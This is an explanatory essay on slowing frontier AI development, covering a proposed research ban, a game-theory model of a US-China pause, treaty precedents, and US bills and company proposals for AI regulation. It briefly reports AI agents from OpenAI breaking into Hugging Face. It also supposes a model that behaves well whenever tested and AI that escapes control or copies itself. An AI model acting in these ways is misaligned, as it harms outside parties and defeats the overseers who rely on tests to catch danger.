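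Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 63% with 100 people, but only 10% with ten. AI systems could soon let a small team do work that used to need a large one, and they are much easier to copy and hide than scientists, so relying on whistleblowers would be risky for an agreement meant to last for decades.

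Closely monitoring large computing clusters would also make a research ban easier to enforce, even if inspectors never found small experiments. A secret team could find a promising method on eight chips, but it would need far more chips to confirm that the method still helped at full size.

The ban might also work without catching everyone. Scher guesses informally that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, since most companies and investors obey the law. If methods now improve threefold a year, and progress is proportional to effort, a tenth of the effort would improve them by a factor of 3^0.1 ≈ 1.12, or 12% a year. It would then be 42 years before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's runs of 10²⁶, instead of about four. A secret state project, a large number of AI researchers, or one lucky discovery like the transformer could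 invalidate this estimate.

Scher leaves open which research an agreement should ban. This is a serious gap because inspectors cannot reliably recognise a violation that nobody has defined. A vague ban would also discourage permitted safety work, since researchers would not know what they might be arrested for.

### Secrets, surveillance and small users

Neither American nor Chinese companies would want the other country's inspectors to read their training code, and visits could also help spies steal a model. The security processors and shared computers described above are meant to solve this by reporting only whether the work complied with the rules. For tests of finished models, some Nvidia chips can already run code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart warn that this protection may not be strong enough against a determined government.

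Hardware that protects one country's secrets can look like a threat to another. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether required security features would damage global trust in American technology. They might well if only American officials controlled them. Both countries would need to be able to examine the design and test random chips from the production line.

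Location checks intrude relatively little on ordinary users, because they show roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing. Monitoring research is much more intrusive. Scher's list includes spying software on researchers' work computers, sting operations and checks on what people ask AI models to do. He admits that some of his measures may be undesirable. Automated filters could pass only suspected violations to inspectors, and a researcher's own government could supervise interviews. These safeguards would help, but a government that already spies on its critics could use a research treaty as an excuse to watch more of them. Scher argues that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but those systems' records include what people wrote to them.

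The burden on small users depends mainly on how low the cap is. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 can do about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. Exceeding a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year would therefore take about 8,000 chips, so inspectors could leave nearly every university and small company alone unless they suspected several sites of working together. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 80 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to visit many hospitals, universities and start-ups that had no interest in building superintelligence.

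## Would rival countries agree to slow down and keep to it?

The United States and China might both be safer if they slowed AI development together, but each would gain by continuing in secret. Neither has agreed to a limit that anyone could verify, and inspectors can work only where governments let them in.

### When restraint pays

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), illustrates this problem with hypothetical numbers. A leading and a following country, here the United States and China, each choose whether to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 point to each country. Strategic control of AI is worth another 4 points, which they share equally if both pause or both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all the benefits is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both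 do.

If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table gives the American payoff first:

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

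The dilemma disappears if governments think AI is dangerous enough. Suppose, to simplify, that the risk is the same whether one country advances or both do. With Gan's other numbers, the best choice is then:

| Risk of catastrophe if anyone advances | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|
| Below 34% | Advance, whatever the other does |
| 34% to 70% | Pause if the other pauses, advance if it advances |
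| Above 70% | Pause, whatever the other does |

In the middle range, a pause would hold without penalties as long as each government trusted the other to keep to it. Persuading both governments that the danger is real could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections would. Below 34%, an agreement needs a good chance of catching cheats in time.

### Why an agreement has a clock

Gan first asks how long a country that pauses would stay ahead. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. If u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, and its own research continues at a steady speed, then

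catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Suppose China is six months behind the United States and gets four-fifths of its progress from copying (u = 4). If the United States paused, China would need about 12 months to catch up, but only six if it copied nothing.

But both countries keep adding chips during a pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A country that breaks out later in the pause has more chips and needs less time to catch up, even though neither country's AI has improved in the meantime.

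A breakout is worth 3.2 points if nobody discovers it in time. If the other country finds out and restarts its own programme, both are back in the race and get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance q of discovery in time satisfies

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means q must be at least 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of success, and faster inspection costs more. The table shows what happens during a planned 36-month pause:

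| Months into the pause | Months a breakout needs to catch up | Average months to discovery that would still deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would rather race than pay for adequate inspections after month 18.9.

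Cooperation could last longer, until month 25.5, if both countries also did the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, because a pause would then be safer and so more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a breakout to succeed. But if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

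### What the model assumes

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan used them to calculate the share of copying. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In the simulation, however, the United States would still reach the most advanced AI first if it restarted after China had secretly overtaken it during a pause.

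A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a breakout would still have a 68% chance of success, which few governments would accept. To have a 90% chance of catching a breakout within 12 months, each country would have to spend more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

The result also depends on how similar the countries are. If China had as much compute as the United States but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. However, time runs out because compute keeps growing, and a treaty that also limited chip production, as MIRI's draft would allow, could slow or stop that growth.

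A very high risk causes a different problem, because it makes the threat to restart the race less credible. In the AI Futures Project scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level, the United States would rather stay paused than restart if China broke the agreement, and China would know this, so the threat would not deter it. In Gan's simulation, the threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

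### Pause first, negotiate first, or keep going?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He qualified this a week later. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he opposes a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone but would support a verifiable global one that included China. He considers the chances of such a pause "very low", particularly of keeping it in place for long, but added that "we should try".

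Amodei thinks a looser slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would regulate how fast their own companies advance, and export controls, better security and action against distillation would slow China enough to make this feasible. He also expects the Chinese Communist Party to hold AI back somewhat because it threatens the party politically. Gan's simulation suggests that measures to slow China would help, but not much. Halving the rate at which China copies American advances would add 2.9 months to its catch-up time, and slowing its own research by a quarter would add 1.5 months.

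The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause before negotiating, partly to show Beijing that it is serious. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks an international deal is probably necessary because the American lead is much shorter than the time safety research needs. In the group's preferred scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on chips.

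Pausing first would leave little time for diplomacy. The United States could stay ahead for 12 months if China mostly copied its work, but for less than six if the two had equal compute. Washington and Moscow took nine years, from 1982 to 1991, to negotiate the START treaty on nuclear weapons. A unilateral pause could still work if it quickly changed Chinese leaders' minds, but they might also treat it as a chance to catch up.

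Gan also simulated the risk of catastrophe under several policies. One version of the simulation assumes the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. The other assumes the second country carries on and remains dangerous.

| Policy | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if the second country carries on |
|---|---|---|
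| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the United States pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Only the United States adopts a deployment lag | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause, for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

These percentages follow from the scenario's very pessimistic starting point, so the differences between them are more informative than the percentages themselves. A lag in one country can make things worse because most of the delay comes late, when models are most dangerous and China catches up. The second column shows that pausing achieves much less if the other country later finishes the same AI with weaker precautions.

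Many American officials think the United States has to keep its lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Gan's model contradicts the stronger claim that any slowdown would hand China the lead. In the model, American developers could cut research from 50% of their compute to 5% and stay ahead throughout, because China would have less to copy. The margin would probably be much narrower if Chinese companies rely mainly on their own ideas.

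In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead rather than demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would produce military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. In terms of the payoff table, he doubts that winning is worth 4 points.

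### What China says it wants

Chinese leaders talk about AI safety more readily than about limits. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control but opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. A Chinese government safety framework from 2024 warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in Beijing to propose red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

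After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun expressed the same balance, saying the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, the rivalry over chips, frontier models and computing infrastructure is not easing, but both governments still find it useful to talk.

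None of these documents contains an offer to cap compute or admit foreign inspectors. China also has reason to distrust a freeze, which would lock in the American lead. For years Chinese officials declined to join nuclear arms talks between Washington and Moscow because China's arsenal was much smaller, and they could make the same argument about chips.

### What governments have agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They planned the next round of talks for November. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs and said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Some experts still considered the steps important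 because working groups can keep problems from escalating.

The incident channel could be valuable even without a slowdown. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if they believed it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to involve humans in any major military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions coordination on AI safety but no military agreement. Three days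 before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to AI chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and plans to use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is a better forum than a group of democracies. But agreement on these four subjects would not directly slow any country down, and a group that size usually agrees on principles rather than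 inspections.

### Five precedents

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for countries that cheated. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections later. The plan had failed by the end of the year. Soviet leaders would have had to stop their programme and open their territory while the Americans kept their weapons for an unknown period. An agreement that froze an American lead in AI would put China in a similar position. AI disarmament would also be harder to prove than nuclear disarmament, because models are easy to copy.

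The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has worked much better, and nearly every country belongs to it. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the rest agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is not the only reason, since many countries without the bomb could rely on an ally's.

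Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They missed a secret Iraqi programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency later gained wider access to undeclared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors can count chips roughly as they weigh uranium, but chips have many more ordinary uses. A US-China pause would also have to restrain the two leading AI powers, whereas the treaty placed few limits on the leading nuclear powers.

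The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, rich countries helped poorer ones pay for them, and members restricted trade with outsiders. American officials had estimated that the United States would gain from cuts even if it acted alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned gas and later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Secret AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, and a company that gives up a more capable model has no safe substitute for it.

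Without inspections, a country can sign a treaty and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. After signing, it expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted a military cause only in 1992. Western governments were suspicious for years but had no right to inspect. If they had needed to respond within the 12 months that Gan's model allows, they would have been far too late. In AI laboratories, as in biological ones, the same people and equipment can do permitted or forbidden work.

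Scientists have also paused research without a treaty. In July 1974 a group under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments in genetic engineering. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The pause seems to have held, but it lasted only months, few companies had money at stake, and public agencies that paid for much of the research could enforce the safety rules that followed. None of this is true of frontier AI. Even then, the pause did not cover the Soviet weapons programme, which was secretly preparing to use genetic engineering.

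### Races against an imaginary rival

Some past races might have been avoidable, because one side was wrong about what the other was doing. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. But German leaders decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, partly because they expected a bomb to take too long to affect the war. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Fear of this "missile gap" helped to justify a rapid American build-up, but by September 1961 analysts had confirmed only four missiles at Soviet launch sites, when the United States had about forty. The United States later gave up its biological weapons, but Soviet leaders assumed that it was secretly keeping them.

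A government's false belief that its rival is racing can be enough to start a race. Suppose any advance carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, so that each country would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. With Gan's numbers, a government should race only if it puts the chance that its rival is racing above two-thirds. If the rival can see it racing, the rival should race too. Accurate intelligence could prevent this, as could inspections that show each side what the other is doing.

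Governments can also underestimate their rivals. In 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American analysts thought the bomb was most likely to arrive in 1953. A country that wrongly assumed its rival was holding back on AI could likewise fall behind without knowing it.

The evidence on whether China is racing to build superintelligence is mixed. Its AI Plus policy focuses on spreading AI through the economy, and Bessent himself reports that China has ordered few of the best American chips it is allowed to buy, as it tries to develop its own. Neither looks like an all-out race. But in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the company's goal, and a secret state programme would not appear in published plans. An American government would need better evidence that China is racing before cancelling a slowdown for that reason.

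## Could ordinary regulation achieve the same without central control?

A government can regulate its own AI companies without waiting for a treaty or taking them over. Most AI governance scholars favour some version of this, in which private companies keep doing the research but have to show that it is reasonably safe. The requirements can range from publishing a safety plan to asking for permission.

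### How each tool changes a developer's behaviour

The lightest rules require developers to publish information or report it to an agency. Winter and Bullock recommend both in *Radical Optionality* (2026). Publication lets academics and campaigners look for problems, but it has to leave out trade secrets, which a confidential report can include. Reporting can also take little effort. By their account, a rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

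A company that ignores its published safety plan risks embarrassment and, in California, a fine. But disclosure laws rarely require the plan to be good, and they depend on definitions that officials find hard to write. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents count as critical, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

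Employees can report some of the dangers that regulation misses if the law protects them. California's SB 53 protects people who reveal catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Winter and Bullock want federal protection for anyone who reports a serious danger, even when no one has broken a law. They give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning, and doing so would have been legal.

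Outside auditors check whether a safety plan is adequate and whether the developer follows it, but the developer usually chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings taken again. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. AI audits could also use random assignment and a central fund. Rechecking the results would be harder than with pollution, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is deceptive.

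An auditor who visits twice a year may miss what happens in between. Evaluators who work inside the company can watch a model during training and internal use, including prototypes like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called "truly independent monitors" one of the most promising ideas and wanted to require them at every company. But embedded evaluators may grow too friendly with the company, as Karpf warned, and they can only warn of problems unless a regulator can act on what they find.

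Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, which in theory corrects the externality behind the race. It works well for harm of an ordinary size. A company that expected to compensate people harmed by its AI agents would isolate those agents better. But no court can collect more than a company owns. The developer in the earlier example earns $10 billion by launching early and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If the whole company is worth $1 trillion, it expects to lose at most $1 billion through liability, so it still gains by launching.

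Courts also act mostly after harm has occurred. In September 2026, senators were discussing a way to address this, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were meeting a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

A licence goes further, because the developer has to satisfy the regulator before releasing a model. Suppose one in 50 new models is dangerous, and the regulator's test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would stop 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones. Blocking those 49 is worthwhile if a dangerous model could kill millions, but not if it would mostly annoy people. A release licence also doesn't cover models that a company only uses internally.

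The last tool is a limit that applies only after a test finds a specified danger. A rule might require a developer to keep a model's weights under much tighter security once the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Such if-then rules place little burden on developers while models are harmless, so people who disagree about the risk can accept them. But the rules depend on reliable tests, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer that wants to avoid triggering a rule also has a reason not to test thoroughly.

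### The bills before Congress

The proposals in Congress combine these tools. On 2 December 2026 two Democrats and a Republican released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. The third serious bill is a revised FRONTIER Act from Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately.

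| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one | Limits on the pace of AI | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | By blocking it, though no binding federal standards define what is safe | None directly | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing approval for release | None directly | Stay in force |
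| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By refusing release or issuing an emergency order | The regulator could require them | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | No general limit, but some rules on automated research | Mostly overridden for frontier AI |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do to computer security. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Their July bill still aimed at uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan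 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, Trahan had dropped the override and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. The bill would also impose civil penalties for violations, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

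It is also the first federal bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs, and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI might also use the clause to impose a research-compute cap like the one in California's SB 27. So the strongest version of ordinary regulation already includes at least the power to limit compute, but not public ownership or official control over what companies research.

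Much would depend on whether the final text let CAISI reject bounds that were too loose. The draft has CAISI require companies to "specify" the bounds and then keep to them. Without the power to reject a bound, CAISI could not stop a company from promising to grow no faster than it had already planned. American courts are also suspicious of agencies that claim sweeping economic powers from vague wording, so a limit on compute would be safer from legal challenge if Congress authorised it explicitly.

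Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold by the time the evaluators had their full powers.

### What the companies propose

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found such a risk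 would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

The threshold sets how large the harm must be, but the word "foreseeable" leaves largely unclear how likely it must be. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths means more deaths on average than a certainty of 50, but a developer's lawyers could argue that a 1% risk is not imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the procedure more than the threshold. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case in a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock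 expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which is roughly what happened in Gujarat. The draft also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks and gives the department no power to set or update safety standards. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

Anthropic replied that the draft reflected policies it had supported openly since June, and that it would rewrite the section on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough". It also had some reason to want a judge involved, since officials had published no evidence when they recently made it restrict a model. It might be better to let the government suspend a model immediately for a few weeks, then require a court to review the evidence. That would give the company a hearing without making the public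 depend on how quickly a judge could learn about AI.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed something considerably stronger. His five principles for legislation are:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models, and outsiders audit them.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government paces the frontier as a whole.

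Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every regulation. This liability is narrower than what the SAFE AI Act seems to impose, because a victim would have to show that the developer was at fault.

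Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles voluntarily. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that it is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But its own waiting period for new models is only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. That difference suggests how far one company will go without its competitors. In early November, a group that tracks Anthropic had said the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

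Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in it. This "race to the top" may well spread precautions that are easy to adopt. Mowshowitz objects that it works only if Anthropic stays near the front, which pushes everyone to build more capable AI sooner.

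OpenAI has proposed shared limits on capability for developers. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. A capability limit tracks the danger more closely than a compute cap does, and it doesn't weaken as methods improve. But a developer could exceed the limit by accident and then have to lock the model away. Competitors that agree on limits may also break antitrust law unless the government permits the agreement.

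### Prepare now, restrain later

Winter and Bullock think governments should postpone the hardest decisions and prepare to make them well. Under their approach, which they call "radical optionality", governments would keep regulation light for now while building up their knowledge, staff and legal powers as fast as possible. Winter and Bullock assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that a competent regulator takes years to build.

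Winter and Bullock warn against writing detailed rules for technology that does not exist yet, and history supports them. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of the law irrelevant. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Months later DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define which models a law covers and update that definition. They accept that this gives unelected officials more power, and want Congress and the White House to supervise the agency closely.

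The "radical" part is that they would spend almost any amount on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. A measure with a 5% chance of working is worthwhile if success would be worth more than 20 times its cost, and a safer industrial revolution would be worth far more than the salaries of a few thousand inspectors.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for restraint. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, however quickly the tools improve. They doubt that governments can keep powerful AI out of dangerous hands for long, and argue that trying would leave it under the control of a few companies, where one failure could affect everyone. They would rather make society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering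 from harm, which they call resilience. Email filters, for example, can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They also support transparency and incident reporting, which would show where defences were needed.

The Hugging Face break-in provides evidence both for and against relying on ordinary regulation. Ordinary security might have stopped the agents, since they started from exposed credentials. But nobody had adopted those agents, so slow adoption by organisations could not delay the damage. Resilience also helps little against a disaster from which people cannot recover, and much of the disagreement is about how likely such disasters are.

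*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that governments prepare to slow AI down, but do so only if certain conditions are met. A low-regret policy is one that would still be worth having if the feared danger never came.

### Could the evidence come too late?

All of these plans assume that the state will recognise the danger in time to act. A rough calculation shows when that gamble makes sense. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. Strict rules cost society 10 units in lost benefits, and if the danger is real they prevent 100 units of damage. A government that acts now pays 10. A government that prepares pays 1 for its staff and equipment and expects to pay another 2 for rules, because it has only a 20% chance of needing them. But if the danger is real, there is also a chance h that the damage happens before the rules take effect. Preparing is better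 when

3 + 0.2 × h × 100 < 10

which means when h is below 35%. If the damage would be 1,000 units, h has to be below 3.5%. People who fear extinction can therefore reject a strategy that is perfectly sensible for people who fear expensive accidents.

Winter and Bullock would reply that early rules are often bad. If rules written now would prevent only 50 of the 100 units of damage, and later rules would prevent all 100, preparing is better for any h below 85%.

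Preparation reduces h only if it includes the power to act. A regulator with excellent information but no authority would have to ask Congress for a new law, and Congress has argued about AI for years. Amodei had already written in June that merely preserving options was not enough. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would come closer to being enough, since the government could stop a dangerous model while the rest of the system was still being built. An if-then rule can also help if legislators agree on the limit beforehand and a test result triggers it automatically.

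Some dangers give more warning than others. When AI agents broke into one company, the break-in served as a warning and did fairly little damage. A model skilled enough to behave well whenever someone tests it might give no warning, and a rule triggered by a bad test result would then never apply. A limit based on compute or on the use of AI in research has an advantage against that kind of danger because it does not depend on the model's behaviour.

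Politics has moved faster than Winter and Bullock expected. In April they wrote that far-reaching proposals such as a treaty against frontier AI had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. No such law has passed, but by December members of Congress were considering limits on the growth of AI capabilities, and California lawmakers had proposed a moratorium on self-improving AI.

### Who would the rules protect?

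The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, partly because it keeps competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture. Compliance costs are one way regulation can keep competitors out. Audits and reports that cost $20 million a year would take 0.2% of a large developer's $10 billion budget, but 20% of a smaller developer's $100 million budget.

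Lighter duties for small companies can largely prevent this. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act required large developers to have audits twice a year. Smaller ones only had to publish a report with each release, disclose serious incidents within 15 days and avoid knowingly false statements. But *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that a rich laboratory with no revenue could count as small. Its example is Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. A test based on spending, like the one in SB 27, would count such a company as large.

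Anthropic's draft shows another kind of capture, because it mainly protected Anthropic from the government. Its standards were too low to do much to keep newcomers out. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of capture, and his November principles would impose real costs on his own company. So Anthropic has not always used its influence to protect itself, but legislators can't rely on that.

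Keeping the companies out of the process altogether would be hard, because they employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised would have had CAISI develop its tests together with the firms it was measuring. The best defence against company influence is for the government to employ its own experts and pay them enough to stay, which Winter and Bullock also recommend for other reasons. Leaving states free to pass stronger laws helps too, because a company that had won over the federal government would still have to persuade the state governments of California and New York.
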